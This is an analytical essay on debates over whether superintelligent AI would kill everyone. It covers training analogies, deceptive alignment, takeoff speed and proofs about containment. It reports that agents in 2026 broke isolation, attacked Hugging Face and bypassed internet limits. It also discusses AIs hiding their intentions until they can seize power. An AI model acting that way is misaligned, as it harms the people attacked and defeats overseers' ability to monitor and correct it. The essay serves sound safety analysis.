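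Defenders of the book say that MacAskill treats the analogy as the whole argument. They read it as supporting only the modest claim that the relationship between training and the wants it produces is complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares then add that some of the complications are hard to spot or fix, and that some would appear only after an AI had reflected at length, revised itself or built other AIs. If every complication showed up early and had an easy solution, they write, their warning would be about "any fool" building it. This is a fair account of the chapter, but it means the argument depends mainly on the claims that complications are hard to spot or fix. Yudkowsky and Soares say little in the book about what happens when engineers inspect a half-trained model, dislike what they find and change the training.

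### Breeding instead of evolution

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, suggested animal breeding as a better analogy because breeders choose which traits to select. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), those humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until their abilities were far beyond those of humans today. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that breeders also control the animals' surroundings, much as developers decide what text a model sees.

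Breeders do get results they didn't intend, such as flat-faced pugs that struggle to breathe. One defence of the book's position uses the example of the tiger, whose bright orange coat is good camouflage only because deer have trouble telling orange from green. Selection by prey shaped only the features of the coat that prey could see. Human testers may have blind spots too, and an AI is much less familiar to them than a dog and can vary in many more ways that nobody is checking.

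Countless different networks would pass any given set of tests, but training favours simple rules that fit the data rather than picking among the networks at random. A bizarre hidden goal that produces perfect behaviour in every test may be far from simple. So the important question is whether the simplest rule that fits is the one the developers intended.

Training can favour a rule that its designers did not intend. If the people who grade a model's answers regularly mistake confident errors for the truth, a model that learned to say what the graders will approve would score better than one that learned to tell the truth, and the first rule is not obviously more complicated. Christiano accepts this sort of worry. He thinks an AI can learn how the world works more robustly than it can learn to be nice, and that one trained on examples of nice behaviour would eventually learn to predict whatever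 process produced the examples. He also agrees that a capable system with almost any motive could perform well in training, because doing so would preserve its influence. But he thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident about where this leads.

### From safe conditions to dangerous ones

Yudkowsky's other argument about training doesn't rely on the comparison with evolution. Nobody can train an AI by letting it try to kill its operators and penalizing it when it succeeds. Training has to take place while the system is too weak to do serious harm, or in simulated situations. Its good behavior must then carry over to conditions in which it could overpower its operators.

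Good conduct under safe conditions is weak evidence that a system would behave well once it could overpower people. A system too weak to do so has reason to cooperate whether it is loyal or not. Similarly, a ruler who tests a general's loyalty by giving him one battalion learns little, because a general planning a coup would wait until he had the whole army. Testers could stage a fake opportunity to seize power, but this works only if the system believes the opportunity is real, and cleverer systems are harder to fool. Yudkowsky expects training against bad behaviour in such tests to produce narrow fixes that fail once the system is thinking very different thoughts.

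Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a single jump from low intelligence to high. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence grows, so its good conduct only has to carry over to a slightly more intelligent version each time. They can also study deception early, in systems that are not yet dangerous. Yudkowsky fears that a deceptive AI would hide all its other faults, and Christiano agrees that failing to solve deception would be fatal. But he argues that researchers who solved it could then see and work on the other faults. He also doubts that MIRI's difficulties are strong evidence of how hard the problem is. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down, but he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

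Small steps in ability help less if one of them makes the system able to defeat humanity. The steps may also get larger. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects steady, predictable progress until an AI can do research by itself, then a jump, because it would be hard to stop at that level.

By September 2026 Christiano had a similar worry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI might take over AI research entirely within several months to several years. Six months after that, he thinks, algorithms could have advanced more than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expects such rapid progress to make alignment technically harder and failure quickly more serious. It would also leave developers much less time to correct each new generation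 of AI, which his 2022 answer relied on them having.

MacAskill expects a milder acceleration. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said his best guess was that full automation would compress three to five years of progress into one. He put the probability of a much larger explosion at perhaps 10–20%, and thought this forecast might explain much of why he is more optimistic than some of his colleagues. Much of the disagreement about whether good conduct will carry over therefore comes from different expectations of how fast AI will progress.

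### What present models show

An Anthropic experiment gives both sides some support. According to *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgement would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models judged positively about 74% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the task with models that had no memory of the first round, but told them that a positive judgement would lead to the punishment. Positive judgements fell to 3%.

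The reviewer had mainly criticized Yudkowsky and Soares for never establishing that a capable AI must come to want things, and he took the experiment as a sign that models might be starting to. The models were supposed to judge the transcripts, but they based most of their verdicts on the consequences for the author. Someone who sides with Yudkowsky can point out that a want nobody had asked for overrode the task, and that a user who saw only the first set of grades would probably not have noticed. An optimist can reply that the want looks like mercy, which would be a remarkable coincidence if training filled models with arbitrary goals. We can't infer from either reading what the same models would do with a real chance to seize power.

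Such mercy would most likely come from human writing, which language models learn to imitate first. In 2022 Christiano thought there was a roughly even chance that imitating human thought would still be a competitive way to train AI when AI transformed the world. In his 2026 statement, he warns about reinforcement learning as well as the speed of automated research. In reinforcement learning, developers let a system act, score the results and strengthen whatever behavior scored well. This could teach agents to undermine human control, gather resources and hide what they had done, in pursuit of goals that correlate with reward. He wrote that recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical. If reinforcement learning comes to dominate training, the good behavior of models that mostly imitate people will be a poorer guide to how their successors behave.

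Hubinger rates the risk from current models as low but said in the same discussion that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios.

Yudkowsky and Soares's side claims that work on present models is insufficient for superintelligence, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure of that, when the work might include help from AI systems close to human level and extra time gained by controlling them. One reader asked instead why anyone should be confident that the work would be enough. That is the right question for a company deciding whether to build a superintelligence, because the company ought to have good grounds for thinking it safe. But it does not support a probability of 95%, because someone who has no idea whether the work will be enough should give a figure near the middle.

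In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more basic complaint, that predictions of doom can't be falsified. They have a stake, as they open by saying that critics accuse the work of their company, Mechanize, of leading to the world's destruction. If bad behaviour in a test counts as evidence for fatal goals, good behaviour must count as evidence against them, at least slightly. How strong that evidence is depends on how often a system with fatal goals would pass the test.

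Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a system's goals are fatal, and thinks a safe system would pass a test 90% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers her probability of fatal goals from 50% to 10%. If a dangerous system would hide its goals and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 47%. Yudkowsky can give clean results little weight without contradicting himself if he thinks the second case is the realistic one. But then his confidence has to come from his arguments about training, since the tests have barely changed his estimate in either direction.

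### Whether a foreign goal means killing everyone

If training misses its target and a superintelligence with an unintended goal gains the upper hand, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to kill everyone, because people use resources it could use for other purposes and because they might threaten it, above all by building a second superintelligence with different goals. Soares thinks the threat alone would be reason enough, since getting rid of humans looks easier than protecting everything the system owns from whatever they might build next.

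Soares thinks people have not exterminated cows partly because we don't know how to turn a cow's matter into anything more useful to us. The number of horses fell dramatically when cars replaced them. Transformer's *Book Review* argues that humans keep monkeys around even though getting rid of them might suit human aims better, and finds no compelling explanation in the book of why a superintelligence would treat us differently.

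A simple inequality shows where the two sides part. A superintelligence with the power to choose would spare humanity if

v > c + t

where v is the value it places on leaving humans alive, c is the value of the resources it gives up by doing so, and t is the cost of making sure they cause no trouble. Yudkowsky's position is that v will almost certainly be zero, in which case any cost at all settles the matter. Christiano, and later Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that v might well be above zero, and that c is so small that even slight concern could exceed it.

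In his exchange with Soares, Christiano discussed an AI that cared enough about humans to spend a trillionth of its resources on them. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to put the chance of an AI caring less than that at about 90%, and he couldn't see what justified the figure. Humans are the only example we have of intelligent minds. They care about many different things, and most people are at least slightly kind to creatures much weaker than themselves.

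A superintelligence willing to give up no more than a trillionth of its resources could leave Earth all its daylight if it expected to use enough stars. Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, or roughly 450 trillionths, so a system that would only ever have the Sun could not spare that much. If it expected to use a thousand such stars, Earth's daylight would be less than half a trillionth of its total. The first years might be more dangerous than the later ones, because the system would own much less and humans would be a larger obstacle.

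*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* maps the dispute and points to Yudkowsky's essay on the question, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that does not care about humans would not give up even a tiny share of its resources to spare them, just as rich people do not give money to every stranger merely because they would never miss it. He is right that needing few resources would not be enough to save humans. But his argument doesn't show that a superintelligence would not care about humans at all, which is the point Christiano disputes.

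Soares concedes that people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if even a trillionth of an AI's concern was for them, in precisely the right way, but he doubts it would care in that way. The AI would have to care about weak creatures that already exist and about what they themselves want, which is only one of many possible forms of concern for humans. It might prefer to redesign us. If it gave equal weight to every being it could create, it might replace us with others that took fewer resources to satisfy. Christiano accepts that an AI could have views about humans that conflict with our own, and he doesn't treat a little kindness as a guarantee of survival. One reply in the discussion of Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* is that the right kind of concern is less specific than he suggests. People who try to respect others' wishes often just leave them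 to run their own affairs, and an AI could do the same without first working out what humanity would want on ideal reflection.

Even real concern for humans might not last. *What are the best arguments* includes the argument that if AI systems and their successors compete with one another, competition would wear away a trace of concern for humans. Superintelligences should be able to agree to stop such a wasteful contest, but many generations of AI might have passed by then. Humans might still survive without such concern, for instance because they or their allies struck a bargain.

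*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* also objects that the book's account of what AI would want proves too much. It quotes the book's prediction of a superintelligence with "strange and alien preferences", which would not even enjoy the universe it took over. But human values drift too, and our distant descendants might care about things that would repel us. If any large change in values destroys everything worthwhile, the future would be in trouble even without AI. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that human descendants would start from human brains. But present AI models start from human writing, which raises the question of how much that counts for.

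Partly successful training may matter a great deal. People often treat the premises about training and about room for humans as one, assuming that an AI that missed its target would end up with random goals. But if a developer aimed for deep concern for humanity and achieved a hundredth of it, alignment would have failed and v would still be far greater than a trillionth. Near-certainty of extinction requires believing either that training leaves no usable trace of its target or that the trace disappears as the system grows more powerful. The models that changed their grades to spare an author are slight evidence against the first belief but no evidence about the second.

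Christiano's September 2026 statement is grave, but it does not claim near-certainty that a superintelligence would have goals fatal to humans. He predicts that without better alignment, humans will permanently lose control. That would count as doom, but he says only that most people could die as a result. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, while warning that these numbers are subjective and don't come from a precise or stable model. He does not think the AI industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and believes that doing so would take coordination within and between countries.

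## Whether there would be only one chance

A developer who finds that training has given an AI the wrong goal can usually train it again. The fifth premise of the argument for near-certain doom is that retraining becomes impossible once a system can overpower humanity, so the methods that shape its goals have to work the first time. Yudkowsky expects humanity to have only one attempt and to face a deadline, and he thinks either limit alone would be frighteningly dangerous by historical standards.

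### The first critical try

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into Before and After, separated by the first critical try. An AI in the Before period can neither kill everyone nor stop people from changing its goals. Once development reaches After, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. A system could reach After without being a superintelligence, for instance if it could build a more capable successor on computers it had broken into.

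Readers discussing *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* quote the book's online supplement, which illustrates the same problem that makes one battalion a poor test of a general's loyalty. In its example, a country considering a man called Bob as its dictator first tries him out as mock dictator of his town, where the townspeople can still throw him out.

Researchers might try to get around this by reading an AI's thoughts, or by staging a chance to seize power that it believes is real. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that either method relies on a theory of how the AI's thinking will change as it becomes more capable, or how any successors it designs will think. Nobody can fully test that theory until an AI has a real chance to take over.

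One problem with superintelligence is that it may behave well only to deceive its makers. Yudkowsky also argues that, if we know nothing else, we might guess that half of the other problems will appear before this one and half after. About half would then first appear in systems that already had a reason to hide them. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to foresee which ones to provoke, and their solutions would still have to work on an actual superintelligence. This estimate is only a guess, and it matters less if researchers learn to detect deception, as Christiano hopes.

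### Gradual progress and the gap

The line between Before and After could exist even if AI improved smoothly. Many critics answer the premise by denying that AI will leap from subhuman to superhuman ability, but this doesn't settle whether there is only one chance. Such a leap is called a fast or hard takeoff, or "foom" when an AI makes it by rapidly improving itself.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier says she thinks the case for certainty depends on a sudden leap in AI capabilities. She argues that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, humanity will have more than one chance. Each generation of AI would resemble the one before, so what researchers learned from one would still be useful for the next. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it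 has spent plenty of time there. She also cites AI 2027, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which several competing AI systems become more power-seeking over years, giving people many chances to catch them.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* with the example of an asteroid. If astronomers spotted it late, there might be time for only one mission to deflect it, even though everything engineers had learned from earlier spacecraft would be relevant. Harms accepts that working with weaker AI for a long time would probably make people better at alignment, but he regards it as practice on related and probably easier problems. He also points out that the developers in AI 2027 get warnings but, in its disastrous version, lose control because they don't stop in time.

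Part of the argument is about Sable, the AI in the book's story, which works out how to escape its makers when they set it to think for sixteen hours overnight. In the discussion of Harms's reply, Collier called this a sudden break with everything before it. Others answered that Sable has the same kinds of abilities as its predecessors, but to a greater degree. Bensinger says in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares modelled the overnight run on o3, an OpenAI model that had just done unusually well on a test of unfamiliar puzzles. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Sable takes over without any foom (rapid self-improvement).

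Collier conceded that her term was too extreme, but she still thinks the story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity". She would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares claim certainty without ruling out the real chance that a gradual path gives humanity.

Bensinger thinks that gradual progress barely helps. A ruler who gives his general only one new soldier a day is still not safe from a coup, since the general will eventually have enough. Bensinger compares a gradual takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. The soldier analogy shows why slow growth doesn't remove the danger. The cliff analogy is less useful because it assumes that a fall from either height is fatal, which Collier disputes.

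If AI will eventually be able to take over, some system will be the first that can, however smoothly abilities grow. To that extent Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the gap between safe and dangerous systems. But the first dangerous system could differ a little or a lot from the last safe one. One participant in the discussion of *A non-review* observed that a machine built in America usually works when you take it to Australia. If alignment methods that worked on the last safe system had a 90% chance of working on the first dangerous one, the chance of failure at that step would be 10%, even though nobody could try again.

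Every later system able to kill everyone would have to be safe too. If five in a row each had a 90% chance of being safe, the chance that all five were safe would be 59%. The later ones might have better odds, because the first safe superintelligence could help to align them. Someone who expects near-certain doom has to believe either that alignment methods will almost certainly fail on the first system able to kill everyone, or that there will be many such systems, with little improvement in the odds from one to the next.

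Collier also doubts that there is a fixed level of ability at which an AI can take over, because she thinks the outcome also depends on what the AI is up against. AI systems might surpass human experts at a wide range of tasks and still be unable to defeat humanity, especially if other AI systems were helping people. So the line between Before and After could move as defences improved, and an AI that could take over today's world might fail against the defences in place by the time it was built. Mowshowitz thinks that having several similarly powerful AI systems would make things worse, because competition between their makers would leave less room for error and less to spend on safety.

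### Many chances, all missed

*A non-review* predicts that AI will cause growing harm well before it can kill everyone, so if humanity fails, it will have had "many shots and missed them all". In the comparison with Bob, there would be many generations of Bobs. One would do an intern's work, a later one would manage a team, and others might run a town and then a province. Humanity would have no warning only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at their other work, which the paper considers very unlikely.

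One reply describes how researchers could still be unprepared. In it, X is the level of ability at which a scheming AI can reliably hide its intentions, and Y is the level at which AI systems could take over. If Y is far above X, researchers can study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also differ in important ways from the ones they miss. If X and Y are close together, researchers will have had realistic practice by the time it matters. The writer thinks researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance, but that this could easily go badly, particularly if they are in a rush.

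An AI that could hide might not wait. Another commenter suggests that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects a more powerful AI to replace it. A failed attempt would be a very useful warning, because it would give people strong grounds to stop building more powerful systems. It would not show how an AI would behave if it were 95% sure of winning, which the commenter still regards as a new situation. Whether humanity gets such a warning depends on whether misaligned AI systems are willing to let their successors win, and we can't work that out from the definition of the first critical try.

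### AI that speeds up AI research

How much practice researchers get also depends on how quickly AI improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, estimates how fast research effort would grow if AI systems came to do as much research as humans. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends at the time, each unit of computing power could do about ten times as much AI work as the year before, and the computing power available for running AI grew about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would make AI research effort about 25 times as large after a year.

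If humans and AI each contributed one unit of effort at the start of a year, humans would contribute 1.04 units and AI 25 by the end, a thirteenfold increase in total effort. Progress would probably grow by less, because experiments take time and computing power however many researchers there are. MacAskill himself forecasts three to five years' progress in one year, well below a thirteenfold increase.

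Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI for 2026 show AI doing much more of the companies' research, with people still involved. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic rated its Claude models as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

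*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in an independent test, which gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. So AI can speed up many parts of research but can't yet keep the whole process going by itself. However, Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (2026) describes a paper in which more than twenty researchers say some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

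Bensinger argues that nobody should be confident of smooth progress, because even if test scores rise steadily, we don't know at which score a given practical ability will appear. He reports that in 2018 Christiano, who did much to popularise the idea of a gradual takeoff, gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he later lost the bet.

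A 50% chance of a hard takeoff would be a good reason not to risk everyone's life on a gradual one, but it would not be enough to make doom nearly certain. Even if a hard takeoff would certainly kill everyone, a gradual one would have to do so 90% of the time for the overall probability to reach 95%. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument doesn't depend on speed, so they need to show why years of practice on weaker systems would so rarely be enough. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, similarly argues that three years of working with near-human AI before superintelligence arrived would make it much more complicated to judge whether a takeover was likely.

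### Warnings without a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares expect warnings, but they doubt that anyone will know how to use them. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the book's supplement, they compare AI companies with OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate fitted the hull with sensors and treated them as an answer to critics who said the hull would fail. In 2018 the company fired its director of marine operations after he warned that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could give way within milliseconds.

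In July 2022 passengers on OceanGate's submersible heard a loud bang, and its sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The next few deep dives went well, but in June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers are in a worse position, because engineers understood submarines well enough to explain the failure afterwards. They write that if superintelligence killed everyone and humanity could somehow go back a week, experts still wouldn't know what the AI had been thinking.

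The comparison shows that measuring a danger doesn't remove it, and that a warning can be useful before anyone has a full theory. The director who lost his job didn't know which dive would be fatal, but he knew enough to want the manned tests stopped. AI developers could likewise stop after a warning they couldn't explain, if they were willing to accept the consequences.

### The incidents of 2026

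Over three days in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an investigation published in August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them proved willing to join the attack.

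METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. Nothing here suggests a plan to take over the world, but hundreds of agents were willing to attack a real company over something as trivial as a test score. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

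OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. On 20 September another agent got around limits on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company also paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

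Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force.

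These events support the prediction in *A non-review* that AI would cause visible harm before it could kill everyone. They also count against the book's story, in which, as Kraus complained, nobody suspects that a rogue AI is behind the attacks. Within three months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had twice interrupted training and given up a release it presumably expected to make money. Politicians had also begun to react. Axios reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for other senators.

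Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that little of this was binding. OpenAI decided when to stop and restart, and another agent got past its controls 23 days after the largest training run went ahead. Kraus objected to their claim that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", saying it would take a whole book to assess. One summer is too little evidence to settle it, but so far the shocks have led to pauses the company could end at will and promises nobody can enforce. Mowshowitz had argued in 2025 that people who expected every server farm to be switched off at the first sign of trouble weren't paying attention to the world. Nobody switched them off in 2026, though the danger was far smaller than the one he had in mind.

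A good response would also have to fix the cause. One reader of *A non-review* said they would become more hopeful if current models almost never lied in their reasoning, deleted people's code or failed other safety tests they were capable of passing. Another warned against making that the target, because researchers trying to drive failure rates to zero will count every reduction as progress. An agent that attacked companies only when no one might notice would lower the measured failure rate as much as one that no longer tended to attack them at all. To tell which kind it had built, a developer would need to find out why the failures stopped.

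That takes time, and there would be less of it if AI began to accelerate its own development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in one decade, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a one-day deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. If AI were advancing ten times as fast, it would have made ten weeks of progress at today's rate before anyone knew whose agents to stop.

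## Whether a smarter system can be controlled

Noticing that an AI has gone wrong helps only if someone can then stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose any conflict with a superintelligence, partly because nobody could keep it under control. Other writers go further and say that control is impossible in principle, or even mathematically impossible.

### Three claims about control

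The strongest claim is that controlling a smarter system is provably impossible, just as it is provably impossible to write the square root of two as a fraction. A critic could refute this by finding a mistake in the proof, or by showing that the proof concerns something other than control. A weaker claim is that a less intelligent being can never control a more intelligent one for long. One lasting exception would refute that. The weakest claim is that people will not manage to control a smarter system with present methods in the time they have.

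Yudkowsky makes only the practical claim, since he thinks the problem can be solved in principle. In 2008 he said that "impossible" can mean mathematically proven impossible from stated axioms or simply "I can't see any way to do that", and that he had only ever used the word in the second sense. He also warned that calling safe AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would disprove.

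In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who puts his p(doom) at 99.99%, quotes both remarks and then argues for the stronger claims. He writes that people will fail to find a safe design for superintelligence because none exists, not because of bad luck.

In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, defends a mild version of the practical claim. He says that if we build something smarter than people and don't have a good grasp of how to control it, things will probably go badly "by default". He compares this to a first rocket launch by people who know a little about rockets, where so many things have to go right that the rocket will probably explode. He puts his p(doom) at 50%, so he doesn't mean that the default is close to certain.

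### A checker for every program

The best-known attempt at a proof is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They ask whether anyone could tell, before running a program, whether it will harm humans. Their answer depends on the halting problem, a famous result in the theory of computing.

Some programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can tell which will happen for every program and every input. Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could then write a new program that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. The new program loops forever if the prediction is that it would halt, and stops otherwise. When the new program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure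 is wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues use this result as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that always finishes and correctly decides whether running any program on any input will harm humans.
2. Take an arbitrary program T and an input I. T runs in isolation from the world, so it can't hurt anybody by itself.
3. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms humans.
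4. HaltHarm does harm if T halts on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, T halts, and if the answer is no, T runs forever.

In symbols:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = yes, if and only if T halts on I

Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing showed that nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

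The proof is sound, but it applies to programs in general, not specifically to intelligent ones. It is a special case of a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953, which covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. With "prints the word banana" in place of "harms humans", the same five steps show that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it prints "banana".

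Alfonseca and colleagues connect the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one thing it can do harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can contain every such machine, where containing a machine means blocking it whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise.

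*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint of the paper, called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version says this of "total containment" and adds that an approximate method might make the error rate as small as anyone liked, though never zero.

### What the theorem leaves open

Every checker therefore fails to give the right answer about at least one program. This does not imply that all checkers fail on the same program, much less that a superintelligence must be such a program.

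Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made this point soon after the paper appeared. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) observes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. A program that displays "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Engineers have even verified that an entire operating system meets its specification.

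Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that shows both sides of this. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, mathematicians knew the answer only for programs with fewer than five internal states, and attempts to prove that about 40 five-state programs ran forever had all failed. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, though, and each larger case needs more complicated methods. A superintelligence would have vastly more than five states.

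Engineers could also design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, as CSER points out. Turing noted that a person with pencil, paper and a rubber could carry out any program by hand. But people choose what to calculate for reasons, and nobody thinks that being able to carry out any program makes them unpredictable in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues require a checker that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. If it may block some harmless programs too, the impossibility result no longer applies. A checker that blocks everything, for example, never lets a harmful program through. A more useful one could search for a fixed time for a proof that a program is harmless, and block the program if it found none. It would wrongly block some versions of HaltHarm in which T runs forever but the checker can't prove it. All its mistakes would be false alarms. The theorem doesn't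 establish how many useful programs would pass.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they don't think a superintelligence could be one of these. People would want to use it against epidemics, poverty and climate change. It would need powerful sensors and a general programming language, and its input would be the state of the world.

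CSER answers that these problems are hard but not arbitrary, so solving them need not involve running arbitrary programs. That seems logically right. An AI that wrote new code for each task could submit it to a cautious checker first. But the checker might reject most of the code that made the AI worth building, and its owners would then be tempted to switch the checker off. CSER also stresses that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk. So the proof does not establish that control is impossible, but the difficulty that motivated it remains in practice.

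### Provably safe AI

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that Rice's theorem rules out a test of alignment that works for every possible AI. They propose that developers instead build systems that are safe by construction, starting with a finite set of operations proved to be aligned and combining only those. Developers could build an endless variety of systems this way, each with its own proof. Melo and colleagues also want every such system to be guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps.

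Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this helps only with one fixed system at a time. Even for a single finite machine, checking every possible behaviour may take an impractical amount of computation, and an AGI would rewrite itself. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general. He argues that having a second AGI supervise the first doesn't help, because somebody then has to verify the supervisor.

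His conclusion is stronger than his theorem, for the same reason as before. If a robot can rewrite all its software except a small, separate controller that limits its speed, engineers can still prove that it will never exceed the limit, however its behaviour changes. More ambitiously, a system might accept a change to itself only if the change came with a proof that it preserved safety, though the system would then have to reject some harmless improvements that lacked one.

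Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges such methods but says that each sacrifices something, such as the system's freedom to change itself in any way. By his definition, a system under these limits may not be fully general. But a superintelligence only has to outperform people, and nobody has shown that it would need unlimited freedom to rewrite itself to do so.

Harm is harder to define than speed. In the proof about HaltHarm, the harmful step is a command called HarmHumans. A railway engineer can state a safety requirement precisely, for instance that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, but nobody has an equally precise requirement for an AI that advises governments or runs a laboratory. A proof that such an AI is safe would also need a description of the world it acts on. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, doubts that proofs about idealised computers would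 hold for physical ones, and adds that physicists sometimes revise the laws of physics.

Löb's theorem poses a further obstacle for an AI that designs its successors. The theorem implies, roughly, that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI trying to certify a successor that reasons by the same rules would therefore have difficulty showing that the successor's proofs were trustworthy.

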